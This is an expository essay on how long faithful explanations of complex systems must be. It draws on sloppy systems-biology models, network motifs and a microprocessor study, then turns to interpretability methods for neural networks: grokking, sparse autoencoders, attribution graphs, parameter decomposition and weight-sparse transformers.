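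dx/dt = k − dx

and settles at k/d. Suppose also that an experiment measures the final amount well but gives very little information about how quickly the protein reaches it. If log k changes by a and log d changes by b (in natural logarithms), the total change in the measured behaviour might be

χ² = (a − b)² + 0.000001 b²

The first term is the change in the final amount, and the second is the change in speed, which the experiment barely detects. Raising only k by 10% gives a χ² of about 0.009. Multiplying both k and d by a million gives about 0.0002, because their ratio stays the same.

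The sensitivity matrix contains the second derivatives of χ² with respect to the logarithms of the parameters:

H = [2, −2; −2, 2.000002]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Its eigenvectors are the combinations of parameters that affect the behaviour independently of each other, and its eigenvalues measure how strongly they do so. Here the eigenvalues are about 4, for changes in the ratio k/d, and about 0.000001, for changes in both rates together. Physicists call the first combination stiff and the second sloppy. The parameter changes that have the same effect on behaviour form an ellipse, and its width in each direction is proportional to one divided by the square root of the eigenvalue. This ellipse is about 2,000 times as long as it is wide.

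In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) calculated this matrix for 17 published models of processes such as cell division, daily rhythms and metabolism. The models had between about 10 and more than 200 parameters, and χ² was the average squared change in the amounts of their molecules over time. All 17 were sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the longest axis of the ellipse was over 1,000 times as long as the shortest.

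The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between the important and unimportant combinations. If each eigenvalue is a third of the one before, a modeller who keeps the ten stiffest combinations omits only those with eigenvalues at least 59,000 times smaller than the largest. So a short description can get close to the full model, but there is no natural point to stop adding to it. The stiff combinations are also hard to interpret because each usually mixes many parameters, much as a single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated features.

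One of the 17 models describes how rat cells respond to growth hormones. Kevin Brown and colleagues had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. The fit left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50, but the model still made precise predictions, and experiments confirmed some of them. Measuring the parameters one by one would have been much less efficient. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that to make one prediction equally precise, biologists would have to measure all 24 parameters it depends on to within 25%. Omitting any one of about 18 of these measurements would leave the prediction very uncertain.

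Sloppiness depends on the data as well as the model. In the example with one protein, an experiment that timed the protein's rise would determine d, and neither combination would be sloppy any longer. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, warn that new kinds of experiment can make details the model omits relevant, so a model that used to fit no longer does.

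### From 48 parameters to 12

Gutenkunst and colleagues found that the eigenvectors alone were a poor guide to simplifying a model. Transtrum and Qiu (2014), in *Model Reduction by Manifold Boundaries*, developed a method that uses the eigenvectors only as a starting point, and applied it to the same 48-parameter model.

Each setting of a model's parameters gives a set of predictions, which one can plot as a point. For a sloppy model, all the possible points form something like a ribbon, long in the stiff directions and very thin in the sloppy ones. Transtrum and Qiu start at one point and follow the sloppiest direction until they reach the ribbon's edge, where some parameters have become zero or infinite. Each edge corresponds to an extreme, idealised behaviour, as the review *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) explains. In the example with one protein, k and d grow together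 without limit. Dividing the equation by d gives

(1/d) dx/dt = k/d − x

and the left side shrinks to zero as d grows. What remains is x = k/d, which has one parameter, the ratio, instead of two. It also has a plain meaning, which is that the protein reaches its final level instantly.

Transtrum and Qiu then adjust the simpler model to match the original, recalculate the matrix, and repeat. Repeating these steps reduced the model from 48 parameters to 12, and from 15 independent equations to 6. The smaller model fits the same data and makes the same predictions as the original.

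They also kept the connection to the original parameters. In the full model, a protein called C3G affects another, ERK, through a chain of reactions. The reduced model has a direct link from C3G to ERK, whose strength is

φ = (a₁ × a₂ × a₃ × a₄)/(b₁ × b₂ × b₃)

where the letters on the right are constants from the original reactions. (Transtrum and Qiu count eight parameters in this chain, but their formula contains seven.) If a mutation doubles a₁ and a drug doubles b₁, the effect on ERK stays the same.

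The reduced model no longer represents every step in the chain separately, and the constants can't be recovered from φ. It also can't predict the amounts of molecules that Brown's experiments hadn't measured. In *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems*, Transtrum and Qiu (2015) show how the size of the reduced model depends on what it has to reproduce:

| What the reduced model must reproduce | Parameters |
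|---|---|
| Every molecule in the original model | 18 |
| The molecules that Brown's experiments measured | 12 |
| The response of ERK to two hormones | 6 |
| The response of ERK to one of these hormones | 4 |

The smallest of these models is a negative feedback loop, in which ERK activates a molecule that then suppresses ERK. This explains why ERK rises after the hormone arrives and then falls back. Transtrum and Qiu reduced the model to two parameters, which still produced a rise and fall but no longer matched the exact curve. One of the two parameters combines 21 of the original rate constants and concentrations. So the loop is easy to understand, but predicting the effect of a particular drug still requires the long formula that combines those 21 quantities.

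The method starts from a fairly complete model, so it can't replace building one. During this reduction, the search for an edge went wrong twice, and the researchers had to guide it by hand. They estimated that the method would work for models with up to several hundred parameters.

There is some evidence that its results are biologically meaningful. In *Can model reduction replace expert intuition for modeling complex biological systems?*, Petrie, Bjork and Transtrum applied it to another signalling system, the Wnt pathway, and got models that closely resembled the ones experts had proposed by intuition.

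### Recurring circuits

A complicated signalling model that reduces to a familiar feedback loop fits an optimistic view of biology, which John Wentworth argued for in a 2019 review of Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*. Wentworth recalled a talk by a biologist who had used a genetic algorithm to evolve an electronic circuit and then asked an engineer to analyse it. The engineer refused because nobody had designed the circuit for people to understand. Wentworth used to expect organisms and neural networks to be just as opaque, but changed his mind, partly because of Alon's book.

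Alon and his colleagues looked for what they call network motifs, small patterns of connection that occur much more often than chance would predict. The book describes a map of gene regulation in *E. coli* with 424 nodes and 519 connections. In the real network, 40 nodes regulate themselves, compared with about one if the connections were random.

Another motif is the feedforward loop, in which X switches on both Y and Z, and Y also helps switch on Z. In one version, Z needs both X and Y. Suppose Y takes 10 minutes to build up. If X is active for 5 minutes, Z never switches on, but if X is active for 30 minutes, Z switches on after 10 minutes and stops as soon as X does. The loop therefore filters out brief signals, which may just be noise, but switches off without delay. A biologist who knows this can make a good guess at what an unfamiliar set of genes does from how they are connected.

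Transtrum and Qiu cite an exhaustive search of three-node networks. Every network that could respond to a signal and then reset belonged to one of two families. This supports Wentworth's optimism, since evolution has only a few simple ways to do this particular job.

But a wiring diagram alone doesn't establish what a circuit does. Transtrum and Qiu point out that networks with the same wiring may or may not reset themselves, depending on their parameters. They also found that a feedback loop and a type of feedforward loop could give indistinguishable responses when a signal switched on and stayed on. A biologist who recorded only those responses couldn't tell which mechanism produced them. Similarly, two different algorithms could both pass the causal tests on the network that computed XOR. Motifs are therefore good hypotheses, but biologists still have to test them. Each motif also describes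 only a few of a cell's thousands of parts.

### A neuroscientist and a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether standard research methods could find the organisation of a system that people already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers know how it works at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using parts such as registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which adds them. The arithmetic unit consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

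A reverse-engineering team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how all its 3,510 transistors were connected. Jonas and Kording used a simulation based on this map. The simulation could start up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They treated the games as the chip's behaviours and studied the simulated chip with methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

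They first disabled one transistor at a time. When disabled, 1,565 transistors made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 affected only one or two games. No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game. Each helps with a basic operation, such as adding two binary digits, that one game needs and another doesn't. But a neuroscientist who saw these results might conclude that some of the 385 were "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

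Recording the transistors' activity could be just as misleading. A few transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, as some neurons in the visual system respond to brightness. But Jonas and Kording knew that the five they examined had no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness.

Other methods found some real structure. Grouping transistors by their connections picked out those that store information from one step to the next. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions of the chip correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all the transistors with six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Even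 together, these results did not produce the account that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches and carries out instructions.

This is strong evidence that complete data don't lead to understanding on their own, but weaker evidence that complex systems are beyond understanding, because the chip has a clear explanation that the methods missed. The experiments were also limited because the simulation was too slow to play the games, so Jonas and Kording studied the chip only as it started them. They acknowledge that disabling transistors could have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single operation. They also think a researcher who already understood binary numbers might find an adding circuit by controlling the inputs to part of the chip.

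That second approach is close to an interchange intervention, like the swap that tested for a partial sum in the network that adds three digits. Jonas and Kording didn't try such swaps, so their results don't show how well swaps would work on a chip. Alon's approach to cells also begins with a proposed function, in his case for a small circuit, which experiments can then confirm or rule out.

### Cells compared with networks

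A trained neural network is easier to study than a living cell in nearly every practical respect. Its developers have the exact weights, can make perfect copies, and can repeat a run with a single change. Biologists work with cells that differ from one another and that they can only partly observe. Karr and colleagues simulated the deletion of every gene, but measured the growth of only 12 altered strains in the laboratory. A researcher can ablate thousands of parts of a network without a laboratory.

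For biologists, the main drawback of a detailed model is that the errors in its many uncertain parameters add up. A copy of a neural network has no such errors, even with a trillion weights, because the weights are exact. The warning that very detailed models may predict badly therefore doesn't apply to the network itself, and neither does Gutenkunst and colleagues' advice to fit all the parameters together instead of measuring each one. Researchers do introduce errors when they replace part of the network with something they have trained, such as a sparse autoencoder, but they can measure these errors by comparing the replacement with the original.

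Human comprehension is still limited, and the best evidence for this is the whole-cell model rather than the bacterium it represents. Karr and colleagues knew every parameter of their simulation exactly and could rerun it as often as they liked, which is much the same access a network researcher has. They still had to do experiments to find out why the simulated cell cycles were so similar in length.

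In one way, the cell modelers' task was easier than explaining a network. They had named all the variables when they wrote the program, so they could plot the amount of dNTPs. A network researcher would first have to discover that some pattern of activity represents a quantity like this. A neuroscientist who studies a chip without knowing what a register is has the same problem, so the microprocessor is probably a better comparison for a neural network than the simulated cell.

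How simple a model can be depends on its purpose, and this lesson applies well to neural networks. The signalling model needed 18 parameters to reproduce every molecule but only four to reproduce one response. Similarly, an account of how a language model adds numbers can be much smaller than an account of everything the model does. White and colleagues' warning also applies, since a detail that makes no difference on the texts a researcher has tested may matter on others.

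An entire language model might not shrink as much as the signalling model did. Transtrum and Qiu's method requires the predictions to have fewer independent ways of varying than the model has parameters. The rise and fall of one protein easily meets this requirement. But a language model also has to recall a huge number of unrelated names and dates, and a few combinations of weights can't determine them all. Large reductions therefore seem more likely for single behaviours than for the whole model.

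Inferring a mechanism from behaviour is also difficult in neural networks, but researchers have better ways to deal with the problem than biologists do. A feedback loop and a feedforward loop may respond identically to a steady signal, but cutting the connection from the output back to the suppressing part would change only the feedback loop. This experiment can be difficult in a cell, whereas researchers can do it in a network by setting some numbers to zero.

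Motifs are harder to apply to neural networks, because Alon's evidence that a few circuits recur comes from organisms that evolved under natural selection, and training a network is a different process. Wentworth's argument is a reason to look for recurring circuits in networks, but researchers can only learn how common they are by examining networks.

Failed predictions also have different possible causes in the two fields. When cells without *lpdA* survived, Karr and colleagues had to consider that the bacterium had an unrecorded enzyme activity. A network's weights are all recorded, so when an explanation of the network fails, a researcher can run both on the same input and look for the first step at which they disagree.

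## How fast do explanations of language models grow as they become more faithful?

Researchers can run an explanation alongside the network it describes and measure how much more faithful it becomes as they make it longer. The easiest case is a small network that learned modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the architecture behind language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The network has about 225,000 weights, but a few lines can describe how it adds.

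### A network that adds by rotating

Imagine the numbers from 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles, and the wrap-around at 113 happens automatically because a full turn leads back to the start. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. The angle for a number a is wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers go around the circle. The network then combines the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

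cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, which is a whole number of turns, so the score is 1. Every other answer scores less, but sometimes only slightly. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, but at frequency 14 the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the total is 5 for 37 and only about 1.4 for 45.

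Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Its last step uses ten patterns of activity, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. When they removed these patterns, the network did worse than random guessing. When they kept only these patterns, its loss, a measure of how little probability it gives the right answers, fell by half. A sum of five cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and replacing the scores with this sum improved the network's performance on addition.

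The improvement is good evidence that the network uses the five waves to compute its answers. It also shows that the explanation is incomplete, because the network does something else that makes its answers slightly worse. A complete explanation would have to include those small errors, which may not follow any simple rule.

The explanation can be short partly because the task follows a rule and partly because of how the network was trained. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. For the first 1,400 passes through this data, it memorised the answers, and a complete explanation at that stage would have had to list about 3,800 sums. The rotation method developed over the next 8,000 passes, and the memorised answers faded by about pass 14,000. Nanda and colleagues attribute this change to weight decay, a rule that shrinks the weights throughout training and so favours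 solutions that work with small weights. Without weight decay or a similar rule, their networks never learned to add pairs they hadn't seen.

Other networks can need longer explanations for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that simple networks without attention used every available frequency, which would be 56 for sums modulo 113, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. The trigonometry seems to recur widely. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

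### Scoring a dictionary of features

Researchers usually start explaining a language model by listing its features with a sparse autoencoder, because they don't expect one formula to cover everything the model does. They score the autoencoder on sparsity, which is how many features are active at once, and on reconstruction error, which is how far the sum of those features is from the layer's real activity. They usually scale the error so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average activity.

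In the miniature network that tracks quotations and brackets, an open bracket inside a quotation gives the activity (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that can use two features reproduces this exactly. If it can use only one, it can at best output half of the quotation pattern, (0.5, 0), or half of the bracket pattern. Either choice misses three quarters of the activity's squared length.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured this trade-off on GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's flagship model. They fitted a formula to the error at different dictionary sizes and numbers of active features. With 32 active features and a dictionary of n features, it works out at about

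error = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

Making the dictionary about 120 times larger, from 131,072 features to 16 million, reduces the error by less than a third, from about 0.42 to about 0.30. The first term halves only when the dictionary grows about 70-fold, and the second doesn't shrink unless more features are active. Gao and colleagues suggest that the second term could come from unstructured noise in the activity. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports similar exponents, between 0.12 and 0.18, for lists of numbers that summarise scientific abstracts.

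A small error can matter a lot if it affects something the model relies on. To check this, Gao and colleagues replaced the activity at one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4.

The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the increase in loss from using the reconstruction with the increase from setting the whole layer to zero. For example, if zeroing the layer raises the loss by 10 and the reconstruction raises it by 0.18, the score is 98.2%. Zeroing a layer raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well, so Gao and colleagues prefer to measure training compute.

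Neither sparsity nor reconstruction accuracy measures the size of the dictionary. With an unlimited dictionary, an autoencoder could give every possible pattern of activity its own feature. It would be perfectly sparse and accurate, but nobody would learn anything from it. People also have to describe the features in words, which introduces further errors. For example, Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an automatic test gave a high score to the much broader description "stop". They found that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

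### Attribution graphs

A dictionary doesn't show how features produce an answer. To study this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a replacement model in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Attention layers move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons process it at each token. The team kept the attention layers and replaced the perceptrons with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate what the perceptrons do instead of copying activity, and each feature can affect all later layers.

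For an 18-layer language model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the team had excluded any on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.

A model that is wrong half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer, so the team made a corrected version for each prompt. They kept attention fixed at the original model's pattern and added back whatever the transcoder had missed, as corrections called error nodes. These changes guarantee that the corrected version gives exactly the original model's output, so matching outputs are not evidence that the two work in the same way.

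An attribution graph shows how strongly the active features and error nodes in this version contributed to one another and to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues used one to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph showed the separate paths correctly but wasn't precise enough to predict every result.

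Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than unexplained errors. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from features or the prompt. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. With 10 million features, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61.

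The two scores differ because errors accumulate along a path. If a fifth of the input at each step is unexplained, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the influence is traceable after two steps. Transcoders that treat each layer separately were nearly as complete, at 0.78, but their paths were longer (3.7 steps on average instead of 2.3), and their replacement score was only 0.37.

A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it by removing the nodes that contribute least. They give four versions of the graph for a prompt that asks for an acronym:

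| Nodes kept | Completeness | Nodes added per extra 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 | |
| 55 | 0.70 | about 2 |
| 137 | 0.83 | about 6 |
| 236 | 0.87 | about 25 |

On this one prompt, each gain in completeness requires more additional nodes than the last. More generally, Ameisen and colleagues report that they can usually remove about nine tenths of the nodes while reducing completeness by about 20%.

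Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simple diagram with a handful of boxes. They chose not to score these diagrams, which leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that mark the prompt as a maths problem. The published scores therefore apply to the large graphs, and nobody has scored the simple diagrams that people read.

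A more demanding test is to change a feature in both the original model and the corrected replacement model and compare the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. As the dictionary grew, the replacement model predicted the direction of the effects slightly less accurately and their size much less accurately. The reconstruction curves can therefore be misleading, because a larger explanation can match a network's ordinary activity more closely while becoming worse at predicting the effects of interventions.

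The graphs gave satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of unsigned notes on Anthropic's work. In one case, Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered a model's refusal of a malware request that a user had disguised with scrambled spelling, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Safety researchers often most want to understand unusual inputs like this.

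Fixing the attention pattern also leaves out why the model attended to one word rather than another. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the answer "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs, which makes them larger. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, researchers at several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method.

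### Splitting up the weights

A transcoder isn't built like the layers it replaces, so it can reproduce their activity through a different computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried to avoid this by dividing up the network's own weights, an approach called parameter decomposition. They trained a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and decomposed the 24 matrices that contain its roughly 28 million attention and perceptron weights.

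Each part is a very simple piece of a matrix that measures how much of one pattern is present in the incoming activity and outputs a second pattern in proportion to that amount. For example, a part might detect the pattern for "inside a quotation" and output one that makes a closing quotation mark more likely. The parts must add up to the original weights, apart from a small remainder.

For every token, a separate network predicts which parts the model needs. Training makes this set as small as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same when any combination of the other parts is fully or partly switched off.

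The words "in any combination" are important because the effects of different parts can cancel out. Suppose one part raises the score of the word "her" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Switching off both changes nothing, so a test that always switches them off together would count both as unnecessary. Switching off only one changes the score by 3, which shows that they matter. The condition also rules out a set of parts in which every training text gets its own invented part that produces the right output. Such a set would be a lookup table with no connection to how the network works, and it would fail as soon as parts for several texts were on at once.

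The supposedly unnecessary parts can be combined in too many ways to test them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues try random combinations and also run an adversarial search for the one that does the most damage.

The result has 9,972 live parts, of which the model needs about 205 for an average token. Each part consists of between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so all the live parts together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers. This is comparable in size to the 28 million weights they describe. But a reader has far less to consider at a time, since 205 parts contain less than 3% as many numbers as the original matrices.

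How well the parts reproduce the model depends on which ones stay on:

| Parts left on | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed parts, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with a predicted importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with a predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

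The loss of 2.72 shows that the parts together contain nearly everything in the weights. An explanation that uses only the needed parts, 205 per token, has a higher loss of between 2.94 and 3.02. The original model gives the correct next token a probability of about 6.7% on (geometric) average, and the needed parts alone give it about 5%.

The adversarial search reveals a bigger weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the altered model's predictions were from the original's using KL divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. A model that gave every token the same probability would score at most about 10.8. So altering some combinations of parts that the explanation treats as unnecessary can ruin the model's output.

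Bushnaq and colleagues want better robustness than this, but don't think an explanation should have to survive every possible attack. Thousands of idle parts each have a tiny effect, and an attack can make these effects add up in a way that would almost never happen otherwise. They suggest requiring enough robustness to cover the changes that researchers realistically want to make.

### Six parts or 150

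Bushnaq and colleagues compared a short and a long explanation of the same prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of parts that could make this prediction with all other parts turned off, and the smallest they found has six. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female from one word to the next, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" by making a pronoun more likely.

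On their own, the six parts in this explanation give "her" a probability of 0.895, much higher than in the original model, which suggests that something is missing. When a short adversarial search chose which of the other parts to leave on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts can produce "her", but they don't include what suppresses the competing predictions in the original model.

An explanation that allowed for such searches needed 150 parts. Under the same kind of attack, it kept the probability at 0.443, closer to the original but still not equal. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the main paths through this larger graph but didn't try to understand all of it.

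In a second example, 14 parts were enough to explain why the model closes an angle bracket after "< u , v" with all other parts turned off, while the more robust explanation had 158. In these two examples, the more faithful explanations were 11 and 25 times as long as the ones a person can easily follow, and each covered only one token from a small model.

The six-part explanation still has some value. It predicted "her" when the researchers replaced "princess" with "lady". They also found six parts that predict "his" after "The prince lost". When they ran the princess sentence with only those parts, the model predicted "his". This suggests that "his" is the default and that the model needs information about a female subject to override it. A researcher could test this without understanding the other 144 parts.

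### Editing a part by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues edited one part of the model to test whether they understood that part well enough to use it. The part responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to colons elsewhere. They kept the pattern it reads and replaced the pattern it writes with one that strongly favours the letter "o". As they had predicted, the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

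The hand edit was compared with ordinary fine-tuning, in which an algorithm adjusts a small set of extra weights using examples. Fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the change with fewer side effects than the hand edit. Fine-tuning on only 10 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit on text near the emoticons, but more on text in general.

The edit shows that the description of this part was accurate enough to predict the effect of changing it, but is weak evidence about the other 9,971 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, because they chose a task that seemed to have a few parts devoted to it. They also used the first editing method they tried, so a better one might compete with fine-tuning.

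### The shape of the frontier

Five frequencies explain 95% of the variation in the modular-addition network. None of the language-model explanations is both that small and that faithful. The princess explanation with six parts is not very faithful, and the one with 150 parts is more so. For the acronym, faithfulness rises steeply up to about 55 nodes and then levels off. For GPT-4's autoencoders, faithfulness is already rising fairly slowly at 16 million features.

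Within each method, the first few parts explain a lot, and later gains require more and more parts. The sloppy models in systems biology behaved similarly, and modellers there also found no natural cutoff.

The points from different methods don't belong on one curve, however, because both axes mean something different for each method. A part of a weight matrix affects one step of the computation, while a cross-layer feature can affect every later layer. Some sizes are for a whole dictionary, others for a single token or a single answer.

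The faithfulness scores are even harder to compare. The autoencoder scored 10% against one baseline and 98.2% against another. Researchers measure the completeness of an attribution graph relative to a model whose errors they have already corrected, whereas the loss of a decomposed model includes all its errors.

Comparing two scores can be misleading even when they are on the same scale. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that their 8% to 27% of training compute compares well with the 10% for GPT-4, especially since they decomposed a whole model and Gao and colleagues replaced the activity at only one layer. But they add that this assumes both models were trained with similar efficiency. The scale is also very uneven, because loss falls slowly near the end of training. An increase in loss of just 0.01 was enough to lower their score from 100% to 82%.

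A fairer comparison applies several methods to the same network. Bushnaq and colleagues did this by training transcoders on the perceptron layers of their own model. The parts found by their own method gave a lower loss than the transcoders at the same level of sparsity, for all three ways of counting sparsity. But they had trained the parts to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer. When they trained both with the same objective, this advantage disappeared, though the parts still did better on tests that differed from their training. The field has no standard set of tests yet, but Barez and colleagues propose one with five dimensions.

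The same experiment produced the most encouraging result about growth. When the transcoders had larger dictionaries, the number of features in use rose almost in proportion, mostly because broad features split into narrower ones. When eight times as many weight parts were allowed, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one that gave 9,972), and the quality of the reconstruction stayed about the same. The number may have held steady because the parts reflect a real division in the network, or because the training method can't find further parts that would improve the match.

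We know less about how explanations grow as the network gets larger. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that enlarging the dictionary reduced their error less. Bushnaq and colleagues have decomposed only small models, so their results don't show whether the 205 parts per token would grow to 300 or 30,000 in a model a thousand times larger.

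## Can a network be trained so that its faithful explanation stays small?

The language models in these measurements were trained only to predict text, not to compute in ways that are easy to explain. But training can greatly affect the length of an explanation. For example, the modular-addition network learned its short method only because weight decay favoured small weights.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried a much stronger constraint on language models, forcing most of each model's weights to be exactly zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, rather than the thousands it has in an ordinary "dense" model, where nearly all the weights are nonzero. This discourages superposition, because a model needs many connections to spread a feature over many units.

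Gao and colleagues trained models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and reset the rest to zero. The models started out dense, and the share of nonzero weights fell gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. The researchers also allowed at most a quarter of the activations at any point in the network to be nonzero.

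### Pruning a model down to one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable contains a string or a set.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers gave every node in the network a switch. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the channels that connect the layers. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training text (mean-ablation). An algorithm then adjusts all the switches together to minimize both the errors on the task and the number of remaining nodes. The circuit has to reach a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Its size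 is the number of edges, or nonzero weights, between the remaining nodes.

The search isn't certain to find the smallest circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues proved is hard to do. The search often left in a few nodes that did almost nothing, and the researchers removed some of these by hand.

Mean-ablation tests whether a circuit is sufficient and necessary for a task. The circuit is sufficient if the model still does the task when every node outside the circuit is fixed at its average value. It is necessary if the model fails when only the circuit's own nodes are fixed this way. In a network with a backup quotation detector, a circuit could be sufficient but not necessary. The circuits in the sparse models passed both tests.

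The sparse model's circuits were also about 16 times smaller, on average, than those in a dense model that predicted its training text equally well. This ratio was roughly the same at every target loss. More accurate circuits needed more edges in both kinds of model, so there is still a trade-off, but at much smaller sizes in the sparse model. Since the two models were equally good at predicting code, the dense model's extra edges must come mostly from the way it was trained rather than from the task itself.

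Making a model of a given size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both. However, counting edges understates the description length, because a full description also has to include the positions of the nonzero weights. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, each position takes about 11 bits, and this number rises as the model gets wider with the same number of nonzero weights.

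### Counting brackets by averaging

Gao and colleagues worked out the circuits for three tasks by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. They chose these tasks because the circuits looked simple. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One of its neurons detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

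The circuit for closing lists is more interesting because it has a flaw. In Python, a simple list ends with one closing bracket and a list inside another list ends with two, so the model has to know how deeply nested the current position is. The circuit works this out in three steps:

1. Each opening bracket activates a few channels that serve as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head in layer 2 combines these into a single value that is high at opening brackets. The head pays equal attention to every token so far, so its output is the average of this value over the whole text. The model uses the average as its measure of depth.
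3. An attention head in layer 4 turns the depth into a yes-or-no answer. It can attend either to the text or to a "sink", an option that contributes nothing. If the depth is high enough, the text wins and the model predicts two closing brackets.

For example, suppose the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After ten tokens, the average is 0.1 in a simple list and 0.2 in a nested one. Suppose also that the text's attention score is 100 times the average, the sink's score is always 15, and only one token of text competes with the sink. Attention depends on the exponentials of the scores, so the text gets

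e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e¹⁵) = 0.7%

of the attention in the simple list and

e²⁰/(e²⁰ + e¹⁵) = 99.3%

in the nested one. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small difference in the average can produce a clear decision.

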